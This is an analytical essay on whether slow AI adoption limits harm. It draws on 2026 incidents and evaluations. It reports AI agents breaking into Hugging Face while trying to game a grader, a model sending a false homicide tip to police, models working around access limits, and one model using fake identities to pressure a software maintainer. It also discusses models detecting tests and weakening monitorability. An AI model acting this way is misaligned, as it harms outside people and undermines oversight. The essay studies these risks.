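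Epoch AI concludes that the danger was more than hype. If such abilities became widely available, software makers would probably have to fix flaws much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks. Surveys of AI adoption could not have picked up this change, because only a small group of organizations had the model.

Keeping the model from the public could only delay the problem. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, other developers progressing at an ordinary rate would have reached the same level by about November 2026. In late August, Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that more than 100 companies had warned hospitals, water treatment plants and other organizations to expect only months to prepare. A few days later, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity risk. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious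 as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned a broad release but would at first limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents in an isolated environment, with some safeguards off so that the results would reflect their full ability. The agents got onto the internet and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, an internal research prototype that it did not intend to release was mainly responsible, although GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

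*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for ways to trick the software that scored their work. They seem to have attacked mainly to find clues about how that software operated. OpenAI let the investigators, two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, work on its premises for a total of six days. They took no payment, and although OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, they noted where it had removed anything important to their conclusions.

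This is hard to reconcile with the claim that risks arise at deployment, because the main model was never going to have customers. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that running an agent with access to tools is a kind of deployment, even in a test. The claim would then hold, but deployment could begin the day a developer finishes training a model, and slow diffusion would give nobody time to prepare.

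The agents used their abilities to take power over Hugging Face's systems without anyone deciding to trust them with it. OpenAI had made this easier by running the tests with access to a shared internal service that had an unknown flaw, as had users of Hugging Face who left login credentials exposed on the internet. After this incident, Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to strengthen the limits around AI systems therefore looks better than their assumption that the limits will hold.

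The damage was small for such an elaborate attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. At the time, the company was still checking whether the intruder had reached any customer data, but it had found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI says its own products and customer data were unaffected, although the agents also exploited one other outside service.

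The damage was limited partly because the agents were trying to get a better test score. An intruder who wanted to cause harm might have tried to corrupt models that other companies download from Hugging Face. So although the incident is good evidence that agents can break into a technology company, it is a weak basis for estimating how much damage a malicious attacker would do with the same ability. One of the investigators, giving a personal view on Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last.

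AI also helped the victim, Hugging Face. Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers* reports that the company used its own agents to review more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions in hours instead of days. It had first tried leading commercial models, but their safety controls blocked the work because real attack data looked harmful. It then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on its own computers.

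Defenders did not quite have the same tools as the attackers. The agents ran on some of OpenAI's most capable models with safeguards switched off, while Hugging Face could not use comparable models to analyze what the agents had done. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the American government had required companies to limit their models' cybersecurity abilities before releasing them. More than 40 companies and other organizations then formed an alliance to develop open security tools. Platformer regards the alliance mostly as a lobbying effort.

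Most of the remedies are familiar. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends isolating systems that run untrusted code and issuing credentials that expire quickly and give little access. It describes the attackers' speed and autonomy as new, but not their methods. If that is right, a company that takes the precautions experts have recommended for years can defend itself against such agents without matching their abilities.

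### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography keeps bank transfers, messages and passwords secret, and proves that software updates come from the right company. It depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A fast way to solve one of these problems could put many systems at risk at once, even if each runs its software correctly.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how the company's researchers used Mythos Preview to significantly weaken HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and to find a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither result affected any system in use.

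The next findings were more serious. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement on December 5 that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers found them "in recent months, while testing unreleased models". The companies said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public. They had reported the weaknesses to the American government, restricted access to them and decided not to publish their methods.

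*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the statement followed a week of conflicting warnings that had rattled markets. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) treats the statement as strong evidence that no cryptographic catastrophe is imminent. Outsiders can't check this while the methods remain secret. But OpenAI and Anthropic have also asked everyone to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. Post-quantum methods rest on different mathematics, and the companies say the weaknesses do not affect the American government's standards for them.

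In this case, the danger comes from knowledge of the weaknesses. If a description of how to exploit them leaked, an attacker might not need the model. Because two companies found weaknesses separately, a third developer could plausibly do the same, perhaps without telling anyone. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that laboratories outside the United States also do AI research.

Slow adoption makes this danger worse, because every organization that relies on the old methods has to adopt new ones to defend itself. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish replacing theirs several years from now, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Few hospitals or local governments are likely to move that quickly.

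A head start helps some defenders much more than others. Suppose technology companies fix half of their remaining vulnerable systems every month, while hospitals fix half of theirs every year.

| Head start before attackers learn of a weakness | Technology companies' systems still vulnerable | Hospitals' systems still vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.6% | 71% |
| 12 months | 0.02% | 50% |

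Six months is nearly enough for the technology companies to secure their systems, but half of the hospitals' systems are still open to attack after a full year. The slow procedures that protect patients from an unreliable diagnostic tool would also leave their records exposed for longer.

After the July findings, the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote that there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at breaking codes (quoted in Willison, 2026). Organizations are already replacing older cryptographic methods, so they can drop a weak replacement before they come to depend on it. Green added that this holds only if AI does not defeat all of the hard problems that cryptography relies on.

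### Adoption is fastest inside the AI companies

National averages don't show where people use AI most. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel (2026) says that people are taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable", which fairly describes the economy as a whole but not Anthropic. The company disclosed in an October securities filing that its engineers were each contributing over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated how much of its research Claude led under human supervision.

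| Group | Measure | Result | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| American businesses | Used AI in the past two weeks | 25% | Late October 2026 |
| American workers | Share of work hours in which AI assisted | 5.7% | End of 2025 |
| Anthropic | Share of code contributions that Claude wrote | Over 90% | September 2026 |
| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development that Claude led | 26%, up from under 1% in February | August 2026 |

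These measures are not directly comparable, and Anthropic has an interest in showing how useful its product is. Claude models also supplied the ratings behind the 26%. Writing 45 times as much code does not mean making 45 times as much progress, since engineers may not previously have bothered to write much of it. Amodei's February estimate of the overall speedup was far smaller. But even if the true figures were half as large, Anthropic would still use AI far more intensively than the average American employer.

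This is not surprising, since AI developers face hardly any of the barriers that slow other companies. Their staff know the models well, can use them before release and need not negotiate with a supplier. Much of their work is programming, which suits AI best. But even if a few thousand people used AI for every hour of their work, the American average would not change noticeably.

Rapid use inside AI companies matters because Narayanan and Kapoor allow one important exception to their argument. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) considers their framework correct unless some discontinuity occurs, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. That would begin inside a developer, so slow adoption in the rest of the economy would not delay it. Narayanan still doubts that any milestone reached in a company's laboratory could suddenly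 put everyone out of work. The rejected research papers from Kirgis and colleagues' test suggest that agents were not close to replacing AI researchers in mid-2026.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a new research organization whose work will include measuring progress toward recursive self-improvement, to get early warnings of its effects. They still expect society to transform only as fast as people and organizations change. But they also expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they want defenses that don't depend on restricting access to those models.

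### What remains of the diffusion argument

The three cases give no reason to doubt that slow adoption still limits the harms that grow with use. AI can't eliminate millions of jobs before employers adopt it, and an unreliable medical tool does less damage in ten hospitals than in a thousand.

For biological weapons, the argument needs a different basis, because one capable user might be enough. An attacker would have to obtain materials and equipment and acquire practical skills that are hard to learn from text, and these obstacles do not depend on how many people use AI. In the Active Site trial, AI did not help novices complete laboratory work, even though experts had underestimated how soon models would match virologists on a written test. The obstacles may be much smaller for someone who already has a laboratory and the skills to use it. Kapoor and Narayanan propose strengthening them,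 for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA more carefully.

The limited damage in cybersecurity so far is encouraging, but slow diffusion explains little of it. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because an ordinary release could have given many people its abilities at once. Anthropic and OpenAI likewise restricted access to their cryptography findings because they could not count on attackers to be slow. At Hugging Face, the damage was small partly because of what the agents were trying to do and partly because the company noticed the agents.

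Defenders benefit from AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. One Project Glasswing participant, the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that advanced models did a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. The signatories of the August letter also said AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But these defenders are mostly large technology and security companies. Kapoor and Narayanan worry about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, and call Project Glasswing important but insufficient.

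They also doubt that governments can keep dangerous abilities from spreading for long, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. They would rather put the effort into resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks. The two approaches can be combined, and Project Glasswing tried to do so by restricting a release for a few months and using that time to fix software. But restrictions on release could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, since the model mainly responsible was never meant for release. Preventing it would have required better containment at OpenAI or stronger defenses at Hugging Face.

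## Would anyone notice a dangerous capability while adoption is slow?

Containment and stronger defenses work best when people know what a model can do. They can find out from tests before its release, from users who discover an ability, from incidents, or from economic statistics. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes oversight as using the more direct methods: auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterward.

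| Channel | What it can detect | Delay | Who sees it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Abilities that testers look for and manage to draw out | None, if testing comes before any use | The developer and the outside testers it admits |
| Discovery by users | Abilities that nobody thought to test | Weeks to years after release | The user, who may not tell anyone |
| Incidents | Abilities that a model or an attacker has already used | Hours to many months after the event | The victim or the developer, if either is looking |
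| Economic statistics | Changes in the output of whole industries | Months to years | Everyone |

Only tests can reveal a dangerous capability before anything goes wrong. Through testing, Anthropic knew about Mythos Preview's hacking ability before it decided who could use the model. The Hugging Face break-in began as a test but was discovered as an incident.

### What productivity figures reveal about a narrow skill

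Flat productivity is weak evidence against broad AI ability at first and stronger evidence after several years. It is practically no evidence at any time against a narrow skill, such as finding software flaws, because the skill affects too little of the economy.

Suppose that American organizations spend $10 billion a year on finding flaws in software and that a new model halves the cost. In an economy of about $30 trillion, the saving is about 0.017% of output. If quarterly growth is as noisy as in the earlier calculation, a year's average typically strays from its trend by about one percentage point, some 60 times the saving. Suppose also that economists would notice a rise only if growth over the year beat the trend by two points. They would then have a 97.63% chance of noticing nothing if the model has the skill and a 97.72% chance if it lacks it, which gives a likelihood ratio very close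 to 1:

97.63% ÷ 97.72% ≈ 0.999

Someone who was 50% confident that the model had the skill should now be 49.98% confident. The amount spent on finding flaws is a guess, but even ten times that amount would leave the ratio at about 0.99.

Flat productivity could be indirect evidence against dangerous skills if those skills tend to accompany broad ability. Suppose a model with broad ability has an 80% chance of being good at finding flaws, and a model without it has a 40% chance. Someone who is 50% confident that a model has broad ability should then put the chance of the skill at 60%. In the earlier invented example, one flat year lowered confidence in broad ability from 50% to 48%, which would lower the chance of the skill only to 59%. Ten flat years would lower it to 44%, which would still give little reassurance to a hospital that has to protect its records now.

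Productivity figures are no better as a warning of dangerous capabilities. A boom in office productivity would not show that a model could break into computers. If attackers used AI to cause enough damage to reduce national output, the attacks would be in the news long before statisticians published the figures.

### Fewer people to discover an ability

Slow adoption could delay the discovery of a dangerous ability, because developers do not know everything their models can do. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues gave an existing OpenAI model arithmetic word problems that took several steps to solve. It answered 17.7% correctly. Without training it further, they added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, and it answered 78.7% correctly. A tester who had asked only for the answers would have concluded that the model could hardly solve such problems.

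The more people experiment with a model, the sooner one of them is likely to find any dangerous ability it has. Suppose a model has such an ability, and each person who seriously explores the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding and reporting the ability within a year. With *n* such people, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.999ⁿ. If nobody would report an ability that did not exist, that chance is also the likelihood ratio for a year without reports.

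| People seriously exploring the model | Chance that nobody reports the ability | Confidence that it exists after a silent year, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 100 | 90% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 27% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 1% |

In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) found Anthropic's evidence inadequate because it relied too heavily on a small staff survey, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR still agreed with the conclusion, partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field since its release. That was reasonable because many people had used the model, but a lack of public reports would not be evidence about a model that only its developer can use.

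Restricting access to a model keeps out attackers, but it also keeps out many of the people who might have found a dangerous ability and warned others. Some people who find such an ability, however, would rather use it than report it.

However, slow adoption by businesses does not necessarily mean that few people are exploring what a model can do. Researchers discovered step-by-step prompting without needing hospitals or insurers to adopt the model. Once a model is public, a few thousand specialists may learn more about its limits than millions of people who use it to write emails. Unreleased models have the fewest people exploring them, and that number would not rise even if every business in the country used the public models.

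### More time to test

Slow adoption can also help, because testers have longer to find a weakness before hospitals, banks or governments depend on the model. They can keep testing after it goes on sale. According to a UK government factsheet, AISI tests leading systems both before and after release, and developers use the findings to strengthen their safeguards.

The extra time is less useful against a criminal, who can use the model on the day of its release. New models also arrive much faster than institutions adopt them. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic released Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos two months after that. Testers may have years before society relies on AI for some purpose, but only a few months before they have to start again with a more capable model.

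Slow adoption allows more time to notice a problem but leaves fewer users to notice it. The extra time probably outweighs the loss of users for mistakes that become serious only with wide use, but not for abilities that a single attacker could exploit.

### Does talk of underwhelming AI lower vigilance?

If people keep hearing that AI has disappointed, they may spend less on testing it or take longer to protect their computers. Todd writes that most people were debating whether AI had plateaued while Silicon Valley debated whether progress was exponential or even faster, a gap in perceptions that could have this effect. But this is one writer's impression of what people believe, not evidence about the precautions they take.

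The claim that skepticism about AI makes people careless about precautions is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it. A researcher could, for example, compare how quickly companies fixed known software flaws before and after the disappointing release of GPT-5.

There are at least some counterexamples. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects from AI, yet they argue for stronger defenses and plan to track whether AI is automating AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected AI to be substantially accelerating research at Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR checked anyway and estimated a speedup of about 2 times.

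These are specialists whose job is to look for danger. But a hospital manager who reads that 95% of AI pilots fail could easily come to expect little of AI and put off a security update. The figure is a poor reason to do that, because it measures whether organizations got lasting value from a product.

### Models that suspect a test

UK AISI has used tests to study more than 30 advanced systems in two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Tests would be the best of the four channels if they always showed what a model could do and how it would behave, but models increasingly recognize when they are being tested.

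In December 2026 UK AISI published results from its tests of models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI says its newer models also increasingly detect tests. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) explains that unrealistic data or inconsistent responses from software tools can reveal a test.

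A model may behave better when it suspects a test. Suppose it misbehaves in 5% of tasks when it suspects nothing, and never when it suspects a test. If it is suspicious in 96% of tests, testers will see it misbehave in only 0.2% of them. If it is suspicious in 10% of its ordinary work, it will misbehave in 4.5% of that work, more than 20 times as often. But if it is just as suspicious in ordinary work as in tests, the two rates will be the same and the test will be accurate. The 96% is therefore worrying mainly if the model can tell tests from real work.

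Passing a test of ability is convincing evidence even if the model detects that it is being tested, because it can't fake a working attack on a program. Failure is harder to interpret. In the earlier example of a failed test, a capable model had only a 10% chance of failing, so the likelihood ratio was 0.11 and confidence that the model was capable would fall from 50% to 10%. If poor prompting, too small a budget or deliberate underperformance raises that chance to 40%, the ratio rises to 0.42 and confidence falls only to 30%. Even this weaker test is far more informative than any productivity figure.

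Testers can also monitor a model as it works, often by having a second AI model review its actions and the reasoning it writes while planning them, so that they can stop it before it does harm. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use as well as in fixed tests, and uses AI agents to look for misbehavior. These methods rely less on fooling the model, but they still depend on the monitor understanding the behavior and reasoning it reviews.

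### Incidents that nobody noticed

Testers have also made the opposite mistake of telling models that a real environment was simulated. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that models including Mythos 5 and an internal research model had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the environment connected to the internet.

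Anthropic had found three such incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what its models had done. The search missed a fourth, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into an outside system in January. The company found it only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

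That result is reassuring about the number of serious incidents, but less so about how quickly they are detected, since one intrusion took about seven months to find. Claude, the company's own model, also did much of the checking, so the search could have missed any type of misconduct that Claude tends to overlook.

Another incident shows how little the people affected may notice. On July 18, an automated test had Claude Haiku 4.5 perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a police tip form. Claude submitted the form, writing that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene. The page gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the instructions prohibited submitting anything destructive but did not rule out filling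 in forms.

Claude's tip entered police records, but the email announcing it went to a spam folder. Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28, 72 days after Claude sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The public learned of the tip on October 9. Police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Submitting a form is not a dangerous capability, so the case is better evidence about detection than about what Haiku can do. The developer had a complete record of the act and the police had the tip itself, but for more than two months neither knew what had happened. A more capable model could do something more harmful that looked just as ordinary.

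The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on what it could fetch. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less serious than the earlier intrusions. It told the agencies and the White House, and turned off live internet access in its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch this behavior.

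On August 4, the British institute disclosed a more serious case. It had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. Anthropic says the model created fake identities to pressure a volunteer who maintained software on the code-sharing site GitHub into approving malicious code.

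Such incidents can also interrupt testing. AISI paused its most dangerous cybersecurity tests while it tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designed the tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute could resume most testing only around the end of September. Safer tests may also be less realistic. A model cut off from the internet cannot harm outsiders, but it has less chance to show what it could do online and may more easily recognize that it is being tested.

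### Known to the developer but not to the public

A developer may not know about an ability in its own model, as OpenAI's researchers did not know what step-by-step prompting would reveal. Better testing helps with this. In other cases the developer knows about an ability but the public does not. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the weaknesses they found in cryptography only in general terms. What the public learns then depends on what the company chooses, or is required, to disclose.

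The clearest example of developers knowing more than the public is how much AI is speeding up AI research. Faster research can shorten the time before a dangerous capability appears, though it is not one itself. Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for this acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained earlier rate and AI's contribution to research is a plausible cause.

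In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR, which saw the private version, calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative.

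The public wording was not false, since it matched the company's central estimate, but it made the threshold look further away than the private figures did. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The public learned this on November 5, almost four months later.

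METR published its own estimate the same day. Its team, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, had studied internal data at Anthropic and conducted about 15 interviews between August 12 and October 29, without payment. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

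The estimate rests partly on an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results:

| Analysis of benchmark scores | Rate since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
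| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

Someone who followed only public releases could have missed the change in the pace of progress. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos with otherwise unchanged progress. That explanation is much less convincing once Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

METR is confident that faster growth in computing did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speedup to AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project, argues that researchers must be getting far more than twice as much done. Suppose better methods and more computing each used to provide half of the progress. To double total progress without faster growth in computing, methods have to improve three times as fast. If finding better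 methods depends equally on researchers' work and on computing for experiments, tripling that pace with the same computing takes nine times as much work. Cotra estimates four to nine times as much work, rising to perhaps ten as easy ideas run out.

Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure, about 12 times, in informal polls on the messaging service Slack. METR treated those answers as very loose evidence. That seems right, given how badly programmers in its own experiment misjudged their speed. The doubling applies only to tasks that are easy to specify and grade. METR reports that AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

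Outsiders cannot fully check any of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a real safety concern as well as a commercial interest. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR could say where redactions affected its findings, which some reviewers have no guarantee of being able to do. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of an October review of another part of the August risk report. That review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), states that Anthropic made no redactions.

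METR also neither requested nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing between safety and capabilities. Within days, however, Anthropic's public position changed. In early November it said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on November 10 it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

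Outside reviewers can help developers notice problems as well as inform the public. Anthropic found the January intrusion because it was preparing records for METR. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks probing the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents, and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected the live system, but METR has not verified this.
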